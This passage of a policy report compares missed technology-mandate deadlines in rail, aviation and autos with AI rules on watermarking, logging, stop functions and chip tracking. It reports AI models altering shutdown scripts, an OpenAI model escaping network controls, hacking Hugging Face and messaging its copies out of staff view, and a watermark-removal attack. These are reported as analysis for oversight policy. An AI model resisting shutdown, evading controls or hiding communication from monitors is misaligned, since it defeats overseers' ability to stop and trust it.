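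Accuracy is the hardest part, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. A detector that checked every trip and was right 99.9% of the time would make 227 million mistakes, almost all of them affecting sober drivers, since sober trips are so much more common. NHTSA gives a lower range, "millions to tens of millions," but doesn't explain how it got there. It cites a federal estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. On that estimate, nearly two-thirds of the drivers stopped by a 99.9% accurate system would be sober. At 99.99% accuracy the share would fall to about 15%, but the system would still wrongly stop 23 million trips a year. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to even 99.9%.

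The agency also has to write an objective test, so that manufacturers can know in advance whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production cars have suitable sensors to try it on. Carmakers have no legal duty to install sensors until NHTSA issues the rule.

An extension could move the rule's deadline to November 2027 at the latest. The section on the expected timeline in NHTSA's February report gives no date. In January 2026, the House voted down an attempt to block funding for the requirement (The Dallas Express, *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*). In July, Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal it (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'*). *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reported that there were still no regulations in late October.

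### What separated the date that held from the rest

Technical readiness fits the results best. The FAA had a finished equipment standard when it set its deadline. Railroads were still writing their standard seven years after the 2008 law, and NHTSA cannot yet write one.

It also helped that each aircraft owner could comply by installing ADS-B Out, whatever other owners did. A railroad had to wait for its hosts and tenants, and the container law depended on hundreds of foreign ports that Congress could not command. Carmakers fell in between, since each could fit its own catalysts but needed oil companies to sell unleaded gasoline.

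Making a deadline hard to change did not guarantee that it would hold. Only Congress could change the railroads' 2015 deadline, and it did so two months before the date. The EPA could give carmakers only one extra year, so the carmakers went to Congress for more. The conditions officials set for extensions seem to have mattered more. Ruckelshaus got catalysts onto California's cars during the year he granted, while the Secretaries of Homeland Security got nothing comparable for the extensions they granted.

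Another weakness of the impaired-driving law is that its first deadline falls on a government agency, NHTSA, which pays no fine for being late. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to *NHTSA facing implementation backlog on mandated safety rules*. The agency has told Congress that complex technical research can delay its rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* notes.

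Regulators can delay a deadline even after they finish the rule. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quoted the agency's head as saying the technology had "not progressed as much as expected." Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

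The five cases show how a mandate can fail, but they were chosen to show different outcomes, so they cannot give a reliable failure rate. Only the ADS-B Out mandate kept its original date, which makes it impossible to isolate the reason. It had a mature standard, independent buyers, a government-built network and nearly ten years' notice, and any of these might have been enough.

### Can a missed deadline still do its job?

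The National Research Council defines a "technology-forcing" standard as one that companies can meet only with technology that has worked in experiments or pilots but is not yet in wide commercial use. On this view, the deadline is partly meant to make companies invest in research, so missing it is not necessarily a failure. The emission limits are the usual example of such a standard.

There is decent evidence that such rules encourage invention. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation stimulated more invention than public research spending did in equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from power plant exhaust, and that companies responded even to rules they only expected. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated under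 the emission limits between 1970 and 1998.

Airbags are a difficult case for this argument. In 1970 federal regulators ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically by July 1973, and officials made clear that they meant airbags. General Motors offered them from 1974 to 1976 but sold only about 10,000. In 1988 Chrysler became the first company to make them standard across its domestic cars.

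Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, counted 6,357 patents on car safety and 2,108 on emission control between 1968 and 1998. Both kinds rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. Safety patents tended to increase the year after the cost of complying with safety rules rose, even after allowing for the general trend in car patents. The airbag mandate may well have encouraged research, but drivers waited about 15 years to benefit, so patents are a poor measure of whether a safety deadline has worked.

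Researchers disagree about why catalysts succeeded first. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the difference came from politics and the regulatory process, not from cost or complexity. In earlier work they stressed that the road safety agency could postpone its own airbag rule, while the EPA soon had to ask Congress for a delay. Lee and colleagues reply that a technology can appear in a few cars without being mature. Both explanations are plausible, and two mandates are too few to choose between them.

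A government can avoid this gamble by requiring only technology that already works. According to the National Research Council, European regulators adopted new emission controls after those controls had succeeded in the American market. Mashaw and Harfst found that when NHTSA returned to writing rules after 1991, it too mostly required wider use of existing technology instead of forcing the development of new kinds. This approach is safer, but it depends on someone else trying the technology first.

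### Canada waited, and is still waiting

Canadian National and Canadian Pacific installed positive train control on more than 5,200 miles of their American track because the 2008 US law required it, and they equipped many of their locomotives. They did not extend the system to their main lines in Canada, which had no such law.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, first called for better backup for signals in 2000. It asked for automatic train control in 2013 and again in 2022. The board's *TSB Recommendation R22-04* notes that a working group of government, industry and unions began studying the question in 2014. The United States finished installing train control on its required network before Canada had a plan. The board counted 80 accidents and incidents since 1990 that such a system might have prevented.

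In February 2022, Transport Canada announced that the riskiest lines must have automatic protection by 2030. Medium-risk lines would get equipment that only assists the driver. The department then worked on a method for ranking lines by risk, while a standards body published guidelines for making railways' systems work together. But the date for publishing draft rules slipped from 2026 to "2026 or 2027." In March 2026, the Transportation Safety Board rated the government's response unsatisfactory and said the 2030 target was unlikely to be met. The board was still pushing for automatic protection that June, after a near-collision, according to Progressive Railroading's *Canada board continues push for PTC following near-collision*.

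In November 2023, a BNSF freight train crossed from the United States into British Columbia, where its train control protection ended. It later passed a stop signal at 34 mph and hit the side of another BNSF train. BNSF has since chosen to install the American system on about 14 miles of its line there, which the board took as proof that the technology can work under Canadian rules. The decision also shows that a railway can act without a mandate, though BNSF did so only after a collision.

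Canada is the best available guide to what American railroads might have done without the 2008 law, because some of the same companies run trains in both countries. The comparison suggests that the mandate brought train control much sooner, even though railroads met it five years late. Canada may still have been right to wait, since FRA had estimated the American system's costs at about 20 times its safety benefits, and Canada can now buy a finished product and use it only where the risk is greatest.

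Waiting is harder to defend because the government did not reduce the danger in the meantime. In 2025, after a freight company's locomotives hit a stopped commuter train in Montreal at 32 mph, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada asked for immediate interim measures. Transport Canada promised to revise rules, manage crew fatigue better and explore devices that warn crews about signals. The board's *TSB Recommendation R25-01* records its conclusion in January 2026 that the department had not committed to any specific solutions or dates.

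## Which AI laws require specific safety or monitoring technologies, and by when?

Few AI laws require a particular safety technology by a fixed date. The main ones in force in December 2026 are in the European Union, California and China, which each require companies to put machine-readable marks in content their AI systems generate. The EU will also require certain systems to keep event logs and let people stop them, but it postponed those requirements six days before most of them were due to start. American states regulate the developers of the most capable models through safety plans, incident reports and audits. Congress has not passed any of the several AI bills before it.

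The table sorts these laws and bills by whether they require a technology, a result, a process or disclosure.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Type of duty | Technology required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: marking | In force | Technology | Machine-readable marks |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Adopted, starts in 2027 and 2028 | Mostly process, some technology | Event logs and a way to stop the system |
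| EU ban on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent | In force | Result | None specified |
| California AI Transparency Act | Partly in force | Technology and disclosure | Hidden marks and a detection tool |
| China's labeling rules | In force | Technology and disclosure | Labels in file metadata |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | In force, or starting in January 2027 | Process and disclosure | None specified |
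| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Not passed | Mostly process, with power to block models | None specified |
| Chip Security Act | Not passed | Technology | A way to verify where exported chips are |

The EU's ban on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is the only duty of result in the table. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, mentions output filters and training a model to refuse as possible safeguards. A company can choose other safeguards if they are reasonable and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the misuse.

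### Three laws on marking AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust, reliable and usable across different companies' tools, "as far as this is technically feasible." Providers may take cost into account. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing.

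As with positive train control (PTC), companies must have a system but can choose its design. Unlike the railroads, a provider whose marks fail can defend itself under the feasibility clause by arguing that nobody could have made better ones at a reasonable cost.

Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, while older ones had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), which is €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. The European Commission's AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies it supervises that defy its decisions. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €4 million a day for the same company.

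California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). It covers images, video and audio, but not text. Companies must add a hidden mark to AI-generated content, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, and must offer users a visible mark. They must also provide a free public tool that checks whether their own system created or altered a file.

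Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 942, in September 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Eleven weeks before that date, he signed AB 853, which delayed it to 2 August 2026. According to LexBlog, the delay was meant to align the law with the EU's AI Act. The EU later gave existing systems four more months, but California kept its August date.

AB 853 also extended the law to other companies. According to CalMatters, from January 2027 large online platforms must detect marks that follow widely adopted standards. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden marks on products they first make for sale in California in January 2028 or later.

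China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, less than six months after four government agencies published them. Services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata (information stored with the content) that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. They must also add visible or audible labels to content that might mislead people. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find.

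China published the rules together with a mandatory standard for the format of these labels, so companies knew what to build. Adding metadata to a file is also easy. The rules encourage but do not require the harder technique of watermarking the content itself.

### How well do the marks work?

Metadata is easy to read but easy to lose. A screenshot copies a picture without the metadata that records where it came from, and a platform can remove that metadata when it processes an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real.

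A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. It can survive a screenshot, so it helps identify content that people share carelessly, but it is much less useful against someone determined to remove it. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that works without knowing how the watermark was made or having access to its detector. The attack cut the detection rate for the most resistant watermark tested to 43%.

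Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust. In one common method, the AI system uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two equal groups and slightly favors one of them. Anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favored group, which should be about 50% in unmarked text. A passage of *n* words with a share *p* from that group lies *z* = (2*p* − 1)√*n* standard deviations above chance. The table assumes that the share is 60% in marked text and that each word is independent of the others.

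| Passage | Favored words | *z* | Unmarked passages that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 60% | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 200 words, half of them replaced | 55% | 1.4 | 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 words | 60% | 6.3 | Fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 words, half of them replaced | 55% | 3.2 | 1 in 1,300 |

Detection is therefore reliable for a long report but not for a short message, especially an edited one. A teacher who checked 430 essays of 200 words, all without a watermark, would make one false accusation on average, even at the first row's threshold.

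Companies had worried that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Google researchers tested this on nearly 20 million responses from the company's Gemini chatbot and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that by August 2026 Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models, and experts were rejecting claims that watermarks degrade AI writing.

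No current marking method covers all AI content. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can often switch the marking off, so a missing mark does not prove that a person made the content. Under a December 2025 draft of the European Commission's code of practice, companies would combine metadata with watermarks, because each has different weaknesses. Following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so providers still bear some of the risk of choosing an inadequate method.

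### Event logs and stop functions

The AI Act's other technology duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these are used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in this sense just because it is very capable. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity, but they don't require a specific monitoring system.

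Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system has to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system operates. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Companies have to keep logs for at least six months.

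Logging technology is mature, since software has produced logs for decades. Deciding which events to log is harder, because a system may take thousands of steps to complete a task. Logging every step creates a file too large to review by hand, but logging too little may leave out the cause of an accident. Technical standards are supposed to help companies decide what to log.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is running. Where appropriate, they must be able to override its output and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Stopping is simple for a program that ranks job applicants, but a program that controls part of a power grid could cause harm by stopping suddenly, so its designers also have to plan a safe way to hand over control.

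A stop function can also fail if the AI system can interfere with it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave AI agents simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. The shutdown script was on a computer the agents could control, and several models sometimes altered it so they could keep working. Under some instructions, this happened in up to 97% of runs. Designers can avoid this failure by putting the stop control where the model cannot reach it, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

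### How Europe changed its dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It gave companies two years to prepare for the rules on listed high-risk uses and three years for those on regulated products. The European Commission issued its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025.

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to apply to listed uses six months after it confirmed that standards and other support for companies were available, and to regulated products 12 months after. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the link to standards and made those two dates fixed.

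They also shortened the extra time for marking. Their negotiators' May 2026 deal gave existing systems until 2 December 2026, instead of February 2027 as first proposed (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The changes took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Until then, a company could expect the August deadline to move but could not legally rely on a delay.

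According to the regulation, the high-risk rules were delayed because standards and guidance were late and governments were slow to set up national authorities. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025. The regulation states that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant increase in costs. It also states that the marking rules were delayed to give companies with systems already on the market time to adapt without disrupting the market.

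Critics objected to the omnibus for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real." Civil society groups objected in November 2025 that the wider omnibus package would weaken people's digital rights. Both criticisms can be right, because companies still face most of the same duties and people affected by high-risk systems have to wait longer for protection.

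The delay may also permanently exempt some systems. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore gives companies another 16 months to launch systems that may never need the required logs or stop function. For physical products, the new text also exempts later units of an unchanged model. AI software changes often, which may limit how many systems stay exempt, depending on which updates regulators consider significant. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

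The new dates do not guarantee that the missing guidance will arrive in time. The Commission's deadline for publishing guidance on how companies should plan to monitor high-risk systems after release is 2 September 2027, only three months before the first rules apply. Because lawmakers dropped the automatic link between the rules' start dates and the standards, another serious delay could leave them to decide again whether to change the dates.

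### What the state frontier laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on catastrophic risks and set up an anonymous whistleblower channel, according to Pillsbury. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from 1 January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

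A developer could meet these duties without installing any particular monitoring system. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, so if a company promises in its framework to monitor every AI agent it runs internally, that promise becomes enforceable. The company can later change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Railroads had similar freedom over their yearly PTC targets after December 2015.

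### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version on 23 July 2026, and its duties included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations to test models.

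The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It comes closest of the three to allowing a technology mandate, because a federal AI testing center could require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." The center could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Either power could lead to a rule requiring a specific monitoring or stopping system, but officials would first have to decide what to require.

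Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would start in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

A bill announced by Senator John Kennedy would center on a more obvious technology, a "kill switch" for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect it or two other AI bills to move. As of that month, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors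 will have to reintroduce them.

The executive branch has moved faster. In early December a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. To comply, companies need to find qualified auditors but do not have to build anything.

### Verifying where chips are

The federal bill closest to a true technology mandate is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced American AI chips to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, Senator Tom Cotton's original version would have required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

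One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The check can still fail if someone copies the secret key to a computer nearer the server. Slow networks also make the estimate less precise.

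*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and had nothing in writing, so his account is weaker evidence than the demonstration.

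The revised bill allows a year instead of 180 days. It requires methods that are feasible when it becomes law, so companies would not have to invent something by the deadline. It also lets the Commerce Department choose among electronic checks, on-site inspections and other options. If the department chose only inspections, the new duty might involve no new technology.

Stronger protections could take much longer. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that officials would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. The earlier version of the bill allowed one year for the assessment and required the department to act on any methods it found appropriate, while the revised version only permits the department to act. Rehman suspects industry pressure caused the changes. In November 2026, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill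 in the annual defense act. If it became law in December, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027.

### Original and present dates

The dates for the two bills run from enactment, so they will matter only if Congress passes them.

| Duty | Original date | Present date | Reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: labels on AI content | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | No change |
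| California: hidden marks and detection tool | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Alignment with the EU |
| California: large platforms detect marks | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | No change |
| California: recording devices offer marks | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | No change |
| EU: marking by new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| EU: marking by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
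| EU: logs and stop functions for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Late standards, guidance and national authorities |
| EU: logs and stop functions in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Late standards, guidance and national authorities |
| Chip Security Act: location checks | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | Committee revision, possibly under industry pressure |
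| SAFE AI Act draft: most measures | 18 months after enactment | 18 months after enactment | No change |

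## Which causes of the rail delay would recur for AI developers?

Three causes of the rail delay would probably recur for AI developers: unfinished technology, costs that fall on the company while others get most of the benefit, and understaffed regulators. Making different companies' systems work together should be a smaller problem, because a developer can usually install a safeguard without waiting for anyone else. Unlike railroads, developers may also find that a safeguard that works on this year's model fails on next year's.

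| Cause of the rail delay | Compared with rail, for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | Weaker for stopping a model, stronger for detecting misbehavior | A stop system only has to control the computers, while detection depends on how the model behaves |
| Private cost, public benefit | Similar | Monitoring uses computing power that could earn money |
| Interoperability | Mostly weaker | Developers monitor their own models |
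| Scarce shared inputs | Similar where a law requires outside audits | Few organizations can evaluate the most capable models |
| Conflict with other laws | Probably similar, on thin evidence | Several governments regulate the same models |
| Firms too important to shut down | Weaker for training, similar for widely used services | A pause in training leaves existing products running |
| Regulator capacity | Stronger | Models can change during a review |

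### Stopping a model is easier than noticing a problem

The freight railroads' central software was still in final testing less than four months before the 2015 deadline. AI safeguards range from ordinary software, such as event logs, to methods that researchers are still developing. Two incidents at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, show which parts are hard.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Copies of the model had been leaving each other messages in an internal service for managing software components, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's reports. Fortune (2026) reported that the messaging had gone on for months without OpenAI's staff knowing. The company had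 closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads." Part of the problem was therefore that OpenAI watched too few jobs, which it could fix by watching more. It now monitors all use of its most capable models in research.

In the second incident, on 20 September, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) found a flaw in the network settings during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Earlier that month, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI's process is for staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

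OpenAI has since put a central stop system into service. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the wider plan that includes the system. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the results of earlier checks.

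If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks every request until the service returns. A train whose PTC equipment fails during a trip, by contrast, can usually continue at a lower speed. The rule for Control Room can be stricter because a research job can stop at any point without stranding passengers.

On 2 September, OpenAI told Congress that its engineers were still building automated shutdown. Ten weeks later, on 10 November, Control Room covered all research jobs that used the company's most capable models. That was about four months after the July break-in, though some of the work may have begun earlier. The railroads took twelve years to finish PTC. OpenAI could work faster because it controlled the software that every research job had to use and did not have to alter each researcher's program, whereas the railroads had to equip thousands of locomotives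 one at a time.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or the monitoring system orders a halt. In September, nearly all the delay came before that order, so a legal limit on the time between the order and the halt would not have reduced most of it. Even 35 seconds can matter when many agents work together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a group that size does 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds.

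A company that runs its models centrally therefore seems able to meet a short deadline for a stop system. But nothing in OpenAI's experience suggests that a company could promise reliable detection by a fixed date.

### Downloaded models have no central operator

Control Room works because every request passes through OpenAI's software. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. People can then run copies on their own computers and generate output without the developer's approval. Skilled users can often remove any safeguard the developer includes.

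Railroads had nothing like openly released AI models, which people can download and run on their own hardware. A host railroad could keep an unequipped train off its track, and FRA could fine a host that let one on. A legislature could give a similar duty to cloud companies that rent out AI chips. That would reach many large users, but not those with suitable hardware of their own. A new deadline also would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so the time to require a safeguard for openly released models is before their release.

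### Who pays for monitoring?

FRA put the cost of PTC at about 20 times its safety benefits, and much of the benefit went to passengers and people living near the track. AI developers likewise bear the cost of monitoring, while outsiders share the benefit. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company's new safeguards would need meaningful amounts of computing power. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% or so to the computing power that models use to produce their output. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitors everything can run its models about 17% less than a rival that monitors nothing. A failure may harm outsiders, as one harmed Hugging Face in July.

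Monitoring costs continue after the deadline. Once a railroad had bought and installed its PTC hardware, it had little to gain from further delay. But a developer can reduce its monitoring bill at any time by monitoring fewer jobs, so a regulator would have to keep checking that the monitoring was still on.

Developers do have their own reasons to pay for safety technology. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, and stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it closed the gap in its network. In its safety policy, it also promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the most dangerous level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although EU law requires developers of the most capable models to adopt such a policy.

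In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of skipping safety work, so a company that already pays for monitoring has a commercial reason to want one. The request is weaker evidence that OpenAI would meet a deadline than that it wants the rules, since the freight railroads publicly accepted the 2015 deadline and later lobbied to move it.

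### Working with other companies' systems

Ten years after the 2008 law, most pairs of railroads that shared track still could not run PTC across it. A developer monitoring its own models does not have to wait for other companies in this way. Some safeguards do depend on other companies, such as marks on AI-generated content, which other companies' platforms have to read. A rule that let a website identify and stop another company's AI agent would create the same difficulty, because every developer and website would need a common method.

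Standards can cause delay even where systems do not have to connect. The EU postponed its rules on event logs partly because technical standards were late. OpenAI wants developers to write some standards themselves, and in a policy statement it promised to work with other developers on voluntary ones and to press for compatible approaches between countries. The freight railroads worked together on standards for PTC, but they were still finishing them shortly before the 2015 deadline, and the small railroads largely had to adopt what the big ones had chosen. Small AI developers could likewise have to adopt standards that large developers choose.

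### Too few evaluators

Only two companies supplied the railroads' central servers, and about 40 railroads needed equipment by the same date. AI developers could face a similar shortage of outside evaluators. The Illinois audit law, two of the bills in Congress and the White House group's December 2026 deadline all depend on these evaluators.

Some AI developers already share evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, each published an investigation of OpenAI's July incident. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Working for several developers helps an evaluator learn what normal practice looks like, but if that evaluator runs short of staff, several companies' audits will suffer at once.

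Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning. GAO's audits of the railroads did not depend on the railroads' permission in this way.

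Outside testing can create its own risks. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organization's system. Meta traced the internet access to a configuration mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Rushing to hire new evaluators before a deadline would make such mistakes more likely.

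AI also cannot yet do much of this work itself. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tests also become more expensive as models improve, because evaluators often compare a model with skilled people doing the same task. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of their work.

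A shortage of evaluators would also be harder to see than a shortage of parts. A railroad without a server plainly had no working system, but an overstretched evaluator can deliver a report on time by examining less. A developer could therefore meet its legal deadline with a poor audit.

### Other laws that could get in the way

The freight railroads lost about a year because they had put up antenna poles without a required historic review. AI developers also face overlapping rules. OpenAI covers its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and its own safety policy in a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the company's own policy does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. This duplicates work but does not prevent OpenAI from obeying both sets of rules.

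Privacy law could conflict with a safety rule, for example if the rule required a company to keep everything an agent read and some of it was customers' private messages. Antitrust law could also cause a conflict if competitors had to share safety research, as carmakers found with emission controls. These are guesses, and hardly anyone at FRA or in Congress foresaw the problem with the poles.

### Could developers threaten to shut down?

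In 2015 the railroads could tell Congress that enforcing the deadline would stop commuter trains and chlorine shipments. An AI developer's bargaining power would depend on what the law made it stop. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and both pauses affected its research rather than the services customers were using. A ban on further training would therefore hurt the developer first. The developer could still argue that a pause helped foreign competitors, which the railroads could not.

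Switching off a widely used service would also hurt its customers. Since 2 August 2026, according to Constantin, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. If only one company were late, many of its customers could switch to a competitor, but if every major developer missed the same deadline, customers would have no major competitor to switch to. The Commission would then face much the same choice as Congress did when all seven Class I railroads were late.

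The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, comes close to a rail-style mandate. It would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). A switch that could only turn everything off would be hard to use except in an emergency. OpenAI's system can stop a single research job. A regulator with that option could act without disrupting everyone else.

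### Regulators would know less than the companies

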